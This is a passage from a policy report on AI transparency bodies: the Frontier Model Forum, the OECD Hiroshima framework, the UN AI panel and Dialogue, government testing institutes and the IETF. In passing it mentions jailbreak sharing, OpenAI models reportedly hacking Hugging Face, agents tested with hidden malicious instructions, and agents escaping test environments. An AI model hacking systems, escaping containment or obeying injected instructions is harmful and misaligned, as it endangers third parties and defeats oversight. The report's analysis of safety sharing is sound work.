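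Chris Meserole, the executive director, runs the Forum under a board made up entirely of members' representatives. Each voting member appoints one director, according to the copy of the Forum's tax filing on Siviq, a data site. Most of the six directors named in the annual report work in policy or public affairs. In their 2023 announcement of the Frontier Model Forum, the founders promised an advisory board "drawing from a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the members' board.

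### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to steal a model or tamper with it, including who might be behind them and the technical traces they leave.
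- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, hacking, or acting without human control.

This covers security flaws well and dangerous capabilities in part. It leaves out development plans, and a company would share an incident only if it exposed something in one of the three categories.

Suppose a researcher at Anthropic finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards on several companies' models. The prompt is a vulnerability, so Anthropic may share it, and the Forum provides a secure channel to the people at the other five companies who can fix the problem. They may use the prompt only for the nine purposes listed in the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). These include testing their own models, improving safeguards, planning for incidents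 and training a model to close a known safety gap. All nine concern safety or security, so a recipient could train its model to refuse the prompt but could not use the prompt to build a better product.

The Forum has said little else about the route. Its only worked examples come from an early trial, in which it helped alert researchers at other companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's threat reports. Both companies were publishing that material anyway, so the examples show that the Forum knows whom to contact, but give little evidence of how it handles information that its owner wants to keep secret.

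The limits on use also have an obvious weakness. A company can keep a rival's jailbreak on a separate server, but it cannot make its researchers forget that the rival's unreleased model is suddenly good at virology. Intellectual property is probably less of a problem with vulnerabilities, because a jailbreak reveals little about how a company built its model. A report on a new capability reveals much more, so I would guess that members hold back on capability reports.

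In a progress report a year later, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum said that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on prompts that could serve either research or an attack. By May 2026 the Forum was crediting the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

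Outsiders can check very little of this because the agreement is unpublished. The Forum has named the members, the categories and the permitted uses, but it has not disclosed how many items were shared, how quickly they arrived, which companies supplied them, or any flaw that a member fixed as a result. It also has not explained publicly what happens to a company that misuses an item, or how long recipients must keep one secret. The Forum's claim of concrete improvements may well be true, but all of its directors work for the companies the claim describes. The Forum could publish a yearly count of items by category without giving attackers anything useful.

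### Trust inside, silence outside

The Forum argues for keeping the group small because people share candidly only when they trust the recipients. Its May 2026 paper argues that companies will stop sharing if they expect it to lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a lost advantage. A narrow scope also puts the right engineers in touch with one another and spares them many reports they cannot use. This is a good argument when the information shared is about vulnerabilities, because six companies that run most of the leading American models can fix a shared weakness quickly, and each extra recipient increases the risk of a leak.

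It is a weaker argument for withholding everything from everyone else. The Forum's founding mandate was to share information among companies, governments and other interested parties, but in May 2026 it was still exploring what it might share with governments. Its next step was a trial with other AI companies. SpaceXAI and all start-ups were outside the group. So was Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models hacked in July, and the agreement did not entitle it to a warning. If all six members decided that a finding was too embarrassing to act on, no one outside the group would be able to object.

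The same paper separates voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event. It recommends that companies share near misses through the voluntary channel, and that using it should not trigger a duty to report. This is sensible, because companies will share less with each other if they must also report it to an authority. But it would also let companies keep these early warnings from regulators, who would hear only about disasters. Aviation protects people who report near misses without leaving the reports with the airlines.

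The founders do not seem to think the Forum could police them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to a report by The Information (summarised in Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight of the Authority, but went ahead without it when a draft executive order stalled. Like the Forum, the Authority would then be accountable to nobody outside the industry.

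### Competition law

The members are also rivals, and American courts closely scrutinize agreements between rivals under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts condemn some agreements automatically, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

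Telling a rival about a jailbreak so that it can fix the flaw looks nothing like price-fixing, but agreeing to pause development until a danger is under control looks more like a cartel cutting production, even if the motive is safety. Much of what a transparency forum would do is closer to sharing jailbreaks. The legal boundary is uncertain, though, and a company that misjudges it may have to pay triple damages. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust liability may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic limited a joint 2025 safety evaluation to models they had already released.

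Antitrust uncertainty has made members cautious about working together on distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Each company sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service, so the companies could spot a large copying campaign more easily by sharing what they see. Meserole testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports his testimony and adds that the usual ways of getting legal reassurance are too slow. An advisory opinion from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a review by the Justice Department often takes months. In late 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had offered some reassurance.

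The article recommends legislation that its authors helped to develop, and much of its evidence comes from companies that would like more legal protection. It concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating. Still, the government has taken a similar problem seriously before. Companies were once nervous about sharing ordinary cybersecurity warnings, and in 2014 the agencies announced that competition law should not stand in the way. But agency guidance cannot stop a private lawsuit or a claim under state law, and in 2015 Congress passed an explicit exemption.

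A bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July 2026 would do something similar for AI. It would protect companies that share information or help one another to deal with six kinds of security risk, including weapons, threats to infrastructure and loss of control over a model. A company relying on the protection would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to deal with those risks. It would also need internal controls to keep the information out of its other work. The bill would also protect agreements to delay a model, provided that the companies notified the Justice Department first.

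Most of the opposition has been to delays of that kind. In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown at the possible expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). He is not hostile to all collaboration, since he had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines. The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in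 *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was still asking contributors whether safety cooperation needed special protection or fitted within existing law.

A transparency forum would do well to avoid that dispute. It could circulate a warning and let each company decide alone how to respond, which is much easier to defend than a joint decision to hold back a product. Development plans need more care, because competition is supposed to keep rivals uncertain about what the others will release and when. Companies could send such plans to the forum's staff or to governments without showing them to one another. An international forum would also have to satisfy competition authorities outside the United States, which an American exemption would not bind.

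### From a G7 summit to a questionnaire

The public channel began at the G7's Hiroshima summit in May 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made generative AI a concern for heads of government. In December the G7's digital ministers adopted principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code lists 11 kinds of action for them to take, such as identifying risks, reporting publicly and helping people to recognise AI-generated content. Without monitoring, organisations could easily endorse the code and not follow it, so in March 2024 the G7 promised to find ways to monitor compliance and asked the OECD for help.

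The OECD wrote a questionnaire and tested it that summer. Participants complained of repetitive questions and worried about what would happen to sensitive answers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase*. The final version opened on 7 February 2025. The OECD publishes every submission in full, but companies can keep sensitive information confidential by leaving it out.

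The first version of the Hiroshima reporting framework has 39 questions in seven sections. They cover how an organisation identifies risks, how it manages them and protects its systems, what it publishes about its models, who is responsible internally, how it labels AI-generated content, what safety research it supports and how its work benefits society. The questions concern general practices, so a company can answer them all without saying what its latest model can do or describing any incident.

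The OECD published 19 reports in May 2025, and only six more organisations reported over the next year. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by an American policy group, gives totals of 24 by late November 2025 and 25 by 4 May 2026. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* also gives 25 as the total for the first round.

Of the first 24 organizations, nine were Japanese and seven American. The others came from Canada, Germany, Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea, and none came from China. Eighteen were large enterprises and three had fewer than ten employees. The group included developers of large models, telecoms operators, consultancies and firms that build products on other companies' models.

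### How useful the answers are

The fullest review is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two Washington research groups. It draws on all 24 reports, 110 survey responses and interviews with people who had designed the framework, submitted reports or might use them. Unlike earlier studies, it included organisations that had not taken part. Survey respondents were recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey cannot show what the AI industry as a whole thinks. Google, Microsoft and Amazon help fund Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the review appeared. The review's main criticisms rest on the reports themselves, which are public.

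The answers are hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Some wrote as developers, others as users of someone else's technology. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and a third of them relied heavily on links to other documents, which the company can later change or delete. A customer trying to find out which of two suppliers tests its models more carefully would often have a company-wide policy from one and a description of a single product from the other.

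Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm that the organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not check whether the answers are true. The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD can remove it from the list if they prove false. It is unclear how the OECD would find out, unless a journalist or an employee checked the answers. Bogen and colleagues found that most reports did not clearly separate what a company already did from what it planned, and rarely gave figures such as error rates to support their claims.

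The questions were partly to blame, because many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which invites a company to say yes and describe a policy. But the developers under the closest public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and pointed to their own published documents, even though they had the staff to answer in depth. A small company may gain a customer by filling in the form carefully, whereas OpenAI gains little from describing its safety policies again and takes on some risk with every new fact it discloses.

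This helps to explain the weak incentives. A company with unusually good practices gets little credit if readers cannot see the difference, which suits companies with poor practices. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the framework submitted a report, and about half of the survey's respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers should take good reports into account when they buy or fund AI. That would probably do more than appealing again to companies' sense of responsibility, but it would also reward good writing unless somebody checked the reports. They therefore ask companies to state which parts an outsider has audited, who did it and what the auditor found.

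The framework's supporters have reasonable answers to some of these criticisms. Its open-ended questions let both a consultancy and a model developer take part, and many reporting organisations found that the exercise helped them spot gaps and settle who was responsible for what. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participants and heard objections to scoring the reports. A ranking might well have driven some participants away. The OECD's *From "black box AI" to operational AI transparency* argues that voluntary reporting can adapt faster than law and gradually build a shared body of evidence. It compares the reports to large banks' risk disclosures, and the framework to the voluntary bodies that coordinate the internet.

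Both comparisons are fairly weak. Banks disclose their risks because regulators require it, and auditors examine their accounts. The internet comparison is open to Mueller's objection that nothing in AI gives everyone a reason to cooperate the way the domain name system did for the internet. The argument about flexibility is stronger, and the OECD has since used it.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the framework. It addresses the problem of comparison directly by separating model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each answers the questions relevant to its role. It also adds questions about newer technology such as AI agents. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, as well as a preparatory school and the operator of the Paris metro. Anthropic was not on the list. The OECD asked for reports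 by 1 September so that it could include them in its next analysis. Some of the organisations that pledged may not submit reports, and the metro operator's answers will contain little information about frontier models.

The new version does less to address the other two criticisms. Staff still do not check the substance of the reports, and the launch announcement offers no preference in government purchasing. Bogen and colleagues had also pointed out that organisations from 13 countries could not report even though their governments supported the Hiroshima process. Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, which were among those countries, later signed the Call for Control.

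### What companies will tell each audience

The two channels make nearly opposite choices.

| Choice | Frontier Model Forum | Hiroshima framework |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Safety practices, research, and sharing of severe risks | Public reports on risk management |
| Membership | Six American companies | Developers and deployers from eligible countries |
| Decision rule | Each member appoints one director | G7 gives the mandate; OECD runs the process |
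| Access to information | Members only, for nine purposes | Anyone can read the reports |
| Funding and legal home | Members' fees; American non-profit | Hosted by the OECD, an intergovernmental body |
| Breach and exit | Terms unpublished | Removal from the public list |

The Forum can get companies to share working attacks. Anthropic has a reason to send OpenAI a prompt that defeats both companies' models, because OpenAI may later do the same and because an attack on either company could lead to regulation of both. No sensible company would publish that prompt on the OECD's website, where Hiroshima reports appear. The Forum can also pass the prompt on as quickly as engineers need it, while Hiroshima reports are annual.

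Companies give the OECD public statements in their own names, which the Forum's members have no need to give one another. A customer can ask about a statement before signing a contract, and a journalist can compare it with what a former employee says. The OECD's framework also reaches firms that only use other companies' models and would never qualify for the Forum. These firms may be the first to notice that a model is failing in a bank or a call centre, but the questionnaire covers how they handle such failures, not what the failures were.

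An international forum could adopt the Frontier Model Forum's purpose limits and the OECD's public attestations without much difficulty, but combining the two channels would not ensure that outsiders hear about specific incidents. If an agent built on a member's model broke into a hospital, the six companies might warn one another within days, and the developer's next annual report might describe its procedure for responding to incidents. Another hospital nearby could read that procedure but would not learn of the break-in through either channel.

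## The Internet Governance Forum and the United Nations AI bodies

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is an annual United Nations meeting about how the internet should be run. Anyone can register and attend for free, including hospitals, ministers, engineers, lobbyists and students, but attendees do not have to answer questions or act on what they hear. The United Nations designed its two new AI bodies in a similar way.

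### How the IGF began

In the early 2000s the US government had final approval over changes to the internet's central list of domain names, through its contract with ICANN. Many other governments disliked this, and at the World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, some pushed for an intergovernmental body to take over. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group that favours self-governance by the internet community, says the summit began as a hostile reaction by governments to people who were running the internet without them. Businesses, civil society groups, the United States and Europe viewed the existing arrangements more favourably.

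Neither side could impose its view. In Tunis the governments left ICANN unchanged and agreed to create a forum where everyone could discuss internet policy, on condition that its work be non-binding and that it not oversee or replace any existing institution. A forum with the power to decide would have needed rules about who could vote, and the governments had just spent years failing to agree on who should be in charge.

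The Tunis text also gave each group its own role and made governments responsible for "international Internet public policy issues". The Internet Governance Project argues that this never worked, because nobody could separate the roles. An organisation that decides who may run a domain is making public policy, even if it is a private non-profit. The same problem would arise in AI, because a developer that judges a model safe enough to release has made a decision about public safety.

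A Multistakeholder Advisory Group of 40 people plans each IGF meeting. Governments, companies, civil society and the technical community nominate candidates, and the UN chooses among them, aiming to balance groups and regions. Li Junhua, who heads the UN's economic and social affairs department, appointed the current group in April 2026, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) by DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain.

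The group chooses the themes and selects workshops from submitted proposals. In June its members argued over "Governing the Future of Intelligence", the title Kenya had proposed for the meeting in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December. Some thought "governing" sounded too much like "government". Others pointed out that "intelligence" also means spying. The forum makes no decisions, so the agenda is the main thing to argue over.

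### Permanent status and the place of governments

For its first two decades the IGF had only temporary mandates and depended heavily on donations. On 17 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a text that made the forum permanent, as DENIC's *UN General Assembly marks the end of the Internet Governance Year 2025* reported. In the text, the Assembly promised a secretariat with "appropriate staffing and resources". But according to heise online's *The IGF gets a permanent UN mandate*, the UN had not yet said how much it would pay from its own budget, and Germany was contributing one million euros.

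The Internet Governance Project had wanted the IGF to become permanent outside the UN, as an independent body like ICANN. Some developing countries wanted a new forum for governments only. Under the compromise, governments get a place inside the IGF to work out positions among themselves before discussing them with everyone else.

An expert meeting in New York in April 2026 produced a report with 68 recommendations, including one to hold a "Government Dialogue" within the IGF's existing ministerial sessions rather than add a separate government track. According to DENIC, the fear was that a separate track could gradually turn the IGF into an intergovernmental body with a mandate to negotiate, which several governments have wanted since 2005. The experts also asked for multi-year planning and for results that policymakers could use. Four new policy networks, including one on AI, are supposed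 to produce those results between the annual meetings.

### Is it only talk?

In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) support this kind of open meeting but concede that critics have persistently faulted the wider summit process for its lack of tangible results. The Internet Governance Project, a harsher critic, credits private investment and commercial markets with most of the spread of internet access since 2005, and calls the fund the summit set up to connect Africa an "abject failure".

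The IGF's defenders reply that other bodies act on its discussions. More than 170 national and regional forums have grown up around it, so a subject can move from a workshop to a meeting of local regulators. In 2015, for example, an IGF group wrote guidance on setting up internet exchange points, where nearby networks swap traffic directly. Network operators could use the guidance to build exchange points, which the IGF could not do itself. People also move between bodies. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN's new AI panel, previously co-chaired the IGF's leadership panel.

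These benefits are hard to measure, since nobody knows which exchange points operators would have built anyway. They also depend on the kind of information. Advice on exchange points is still useful a year later, but a hospital needs to hear within days about an agent that breaks into hospital networks.

### How the UN chose its AI panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, both limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes an annual report, and governments and others discuss it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out how to select the panel's members. The secretary-general publishes criteria, issues an open call and recommends 40 people, and the assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two members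 may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and must keep doing so if appointed.

The secretary-general, António Guterres, chose the panel's 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates whom three UN bodies had reviewed, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved his list by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records that the United States and Paraguay voted against it. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach", although the list included two Americans. Ukraine abstained because it saw a possible conflict of interest in Russia's nominee, who had links to a large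 state-owned bank. The assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject that nominee alone.

Disclosure rules help only if outsiders can see how the panel applies them. Britain urged the members to publish their procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. After the panel's first report appeared, an article in Tech Policy Press complained that neither the report nor the panel's organisational documents explained how it secures its independence from industry or states. Readers who suspect such influence therefore have little information with which to check, though the complaint does not show that anyone has influenced the panel.

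### What the panel can find out

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The panel analyses existing research and may consult outside experts informally, but the resolution gives it no right to demand anything from a company or a government.

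The panel can ask OpenAI for an unpublished test result, but OpenAI can refuse. Some members come from the private sector and may know more than the public, but they can hardly put an employer's secrets in a UN report. The panel will probably learn most about subjects on which companies already publish a lot, such as capability tests. It will learn much less about training data and what happens to models after release, which are the subjects companies disclosed least about, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

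The panel could still put some pressure on developers by publishing what it asked each of them for and which ones refused. Under the resolution, the panel's reports must not be prescriptive, but this list would contain no instructions to governments. A transparency forum could also use it to decide where to start.

### The Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, invited both governments and other stakeholders to volunteer to co-chair its thematic discussions, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. The high-level session on the first morning gave governments two hours and the multi-stakeholder segment one hour, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

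Non-governmental participants therefore had speaking time and some part in running the sessions, but less say over the results. The co-chairs write the summary, and the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will then hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. They need only take contributions from others into account. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting straight after the Geneva event asked for more transparency about who shapes the agenda. Pielemeier and colleagues add that groups which had offered to run side events learned very late whether they had a place, which made travel hard to arrange.

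Even the attendance is uncertain. The co-chairs said there were 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200. Two other large digital meetings took place in Geneva that week, so the higher figures may include some of their visitors.

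The main product was the co-chairs' summary, which found four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them: AI holds promise if countries weigh it against the risks and build up their own skills; large gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who benefits; everyone must consider human rights, especially child protection, throughout an AI system's life; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Any delegation could probably accept all four. Guterres had named transparency as one of four priorities in his speech to the meeting, but none of the four areas of convergence includes disclosure by developers.

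This was only the first Dialogue, and most of the countries present had taken no part in the lunch at Évian or the Paris Declaration, so attending was itself a gain for them. But a developer could attend both days and speak without disclosing anything new. The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly may decide that autumn whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

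### Governments that test models together

A smaller group of governments tests models itself. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together the AI institutes or offices of Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. The members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and later renamed it and concentrated on the science of testing, as UK AISI explains in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

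Some of these institutes get access to models before the public does, but they have relied on the developers' goodwill. Eight large developers agreed in 2023 to let the British institute check their models before release, but The Logic reported a year later that the institute had struggled to get access. Anthropic's refusal in September 2026 shows that access is still a problem.

The members have run three joint tests, mainly to learn how to test models. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same school maths problems to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, and got scores that differed by more than five percentage points. They compared code and output logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted answers from the model's text and in the limits they had set on the length of its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's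 score rose from 89.9 per cent to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). On a reading test, the three institutes wrote their prompts differently and scored the same model at 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 out of 100.

If three government teams can get such different results from a public model and test, a single score in a developer's report is weak evidence. To validate the score, a forum would need the code and logs behind it. The institutes could easily exchange their code and logs because Meta had already released the model. They might not be free to do so if a developer had given one of them confidential access to a model.

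*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a second exercise, in February 2025, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third and largest exercise tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models attempted tasks in nine languages using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, some hid a malicious instruction in something the agent would read, and others were innocent but easy to mishandle. The larger model passed about 46 per cent of its tasks and the smaller one about 23 per cent. The institutes also tried two other models as graders. Depending on the grader and the language, these disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, usually because they were too lenient.

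The pass rates are alarming but hard to interpret. An agent failed if it helped a criminal, refused an innocent task or could not finish one. On tasks where the user meant no harm, the models did better in Farsi than in English, even when there was a hidden attack. The Canadian team suspected that the models were too weak in Farsi to follow the attacker's instructions, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. The French team advised looking at each kind of task separately. In the exercise's hacking tests, faults in the test machines turned up in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's, so the results may understate what the models could do.

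A hospital choosing an AI agent could not use these results, because the institutes identified the models only by letters. Leaving out the names is reasonable in an exercise about methods, but it would be a serious flaw in a transparency forum. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, was not among the listed participants.

The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice document, the network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It gives outside evaluators detailed advice on running existing tests that software can grade. It leaves out the tests most directly relevant to severe risks, which are attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something. The members intend to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation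 best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### What the institutes may tell one another

At their first meeting, the members promised to share research findings, test results, methods and tools "as appropriate". In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what that should mean for the British and American institutes, which are closest to the developers. For each kind of information, she asks whether it could reveal a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or misuse them.

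| Thurnherr's advice | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing standards and software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Test results after a model's release, detailed test methods, forecasts of capabilities |
| Withhold from the network for now | Test results before release, early access to models, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |

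She is cautious because the institutes depend on companies' trust. If Britain passed a developer's unreleased results to nine other members and one of them leaked, the developer could stop cooperating unless the law required it to. Her fear is reasonable, but her advice would leave the members with a shared definition of an incident and few details of incidents at the companies that matter most. She accepts that members could share less detailed reports or tell a trusted ally directly.

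Canada's institute takes a more open position in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's innovation ministry, ISED. The paper starts from maximum transparency and divides the audience into the public, trusted bodies such as governments and evaluation networks, and the developer. An evaluator could send a working jailbreak securely to the developer or to an institute in the network, while the public would get a general description. The evaluator would withhold questions about weapons, as well as a large part of any test set so that the test remains valid. This advice to evaluators does not oblige any member to pass information on. Earlier in the year, UK AISI had listed what to share as one of the questions that members had not settled.

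### Wide membership and sensitive information

No developer would describe an unfixed flaw in an IGF workshop that is open to anyone. But a small body does not necessarily get good information either, and a developer gets less in return for briefing governments than for warning its fellow members of the Frontier Model Forum. The government network has only ten members, some of them used to handling secrets, yet its published joint tests relied mostly on public questions. Its members may exchange more in private. According to The Logic, Britain and the United States had their own agreement to share information before the network existed.

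A body with many members could still handle some secrets if it had several levels of access. When an AI agent breaks out of its test environment, the developer and a few institutes may need the full logs to find out how it happened. The other institutes need enough of the method to test models in their own countries. The UN panel could work with a count of such cases, and a hospital needs to know which product to switch off. A forum could admit all of them if membership did not include an automatic right to the logs. Someone would have to decide who gets which version and hear complaints from those who get less, but neither the UN resolution nor the network's guidance assigns that job.

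## The Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical standards that let one company's equipment exchange data with another's. It has no members, so anyone can join a working group's mailing list, propose a standard or object to one. People take part as individuals, even when an employer pays for their time. Drafts, emails, minutes and finished standards are all free to read. The Internet Governance Forum is nearly as open, but the IETF also makes decisions that engineers around the world build on.

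Chairs run the working groups. Area directors each oversee several groups and together form the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves standards. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB) gives long-range advice and hears appeals. The Internet Society, an American non-profit, provides the IETF's legal home and part of its funding. Evan (2026), a contributor to an ICANN mailing list, put the IETF's annual budget at one-eleventh of ICANN's and added that the IETF does not depend financially on the technologies it defines.

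### From draft to standard

QUIC, a protocol that now carries a large share of web traffic, went through the usual IETF process. Google's engineers built it for Google's browser and servers, and in 2015 they posted a description as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit and that expires after six months. Enough people were interested that the IETF set up a working group in 2016, and Google no longer controlled the design after that. The group replaced Google's encryption protocol with a standard one, and several companies wrote their own versions of the software and tested whether they worked together.

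The main document went through more than 30 versions. When the chairs thought it was ready, they asked the group for final objections (a "last call"). An area director then reviewed it, the IESG asked the whole IETF for comments, and the area directors read and approved it. It came out in May 2021 in the Request for Comments (RFC) series, where the IETF publishes its documents.

The IETF published QUIC only as a "proposed standard". To reach the highest grade, a protocol needs at least two independent implementations that work together and are in wide use. Nobody has to adopt an IETF standard at any grade, so people usually ignore a bad one. Google moved its browser from its own version of QUIC to the IETF's, which is better evidence of quality than any vote in the working group.

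### Rough consensus

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) gives the fullest account of how a group decides that a draft is ready. Resnick starts from an IETF motto of 1992: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." Running code means working software. Rough consensus requires an answer to each objection, but not everyone's agreement. Requiring unanimity would let one stubborn person stop everything, and a majority vote would let the larger side ignore a real flaw.

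Suppose 100 people support a new protocol and five object that it will congest the network because it has no way of slowing down. If nobody answers the objection, there is no consensus, even if all 100 supporters write in to say the document is ready. The group has to fix the problem or explain why it is not serious enough to fix.

In Resnick's opposite case, half a dozen experts are working on a protocol, and one of them wants to replace a well-known algorithm with a more elegant one that suits his company's hardware. The others reply that the existing algorithm works well enough, even on that hardware, and that a new one carries more risk. The objector then gets 100 people to email the list supporting him, most of them colleagues who have never taken part. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. The chair may then declare rough consensus for the five experts against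 the hundred, because the group answered the only objection and the newcomers added nothing to it.

This protects a group against vote-stuffing but gives the chair a lot of power. Resnick admits that the second case would be the hardest call a chair could face, and that an appeals body would struggle to resolve it. He also warns chairs against two kinds of false agreement. In one, a tired minority gives up with its objection unanswered. In the other, two sides each drop their objections to the other's proposal, which leaves two unsolved problems in the document.

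At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against an option. The hum shows roughly what people in the room think without producing a number that looks like a vote. Resnick thinks it should start a discussion rather than settle it, since the IETF is supposed to make its final decisions on the mailing list, where people who could not travel can take part.

*Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) objected that Resnick was changing IETF practice while presenting the change as a clarification. Older guidelines said that the group's "dominant view" should prevail, and that 51 per cent agreement was not rough consensus but 99 per cent was better than rough. The published version acknowledges that its view differs from the older one. It is also only informational, so a chair who relies on head counts is not clearly breaking a rule.

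A participant who disagrees with a chair's decision can appeal to the chair, then to the area director, and then to the whole IESG. The IESG's *Statement on the Conflict Resolution and Appeals Processes* (2025) clarified the rules for these appeals. The next appeal is to the IAB. According to a February 2026 IAB statement, the complainant must appeal within two months of the decision becoming public and name the decision, the grounds and the remedy sought. The final appeal is to the Internet Society's trustees, who hear only claims that the procedures themselves are unfair.

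An objection can change a draft without a formal appeal. According to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*, more than 20 RFCs have amended the two documents that contain the IETF's basic rules. A working group is merging them all into two new documents. *2026bis update* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the editors removed text from a draft because a participant, Dan Bernstein, pointed out that it went beyond the existing amendments.

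A transparency forum could use rough consensus to write its incident categories and reporting forms, because members can debate those in public. Rough consensus would work badly for deciding whether to publish a particular report. A company might object that publication would expose an unfixed flaw but be unable to describe the flaw on an open mailing list. The chair could not tell a good objection from an excuse without seeing the confidential details.

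### Leaders drawn by lot

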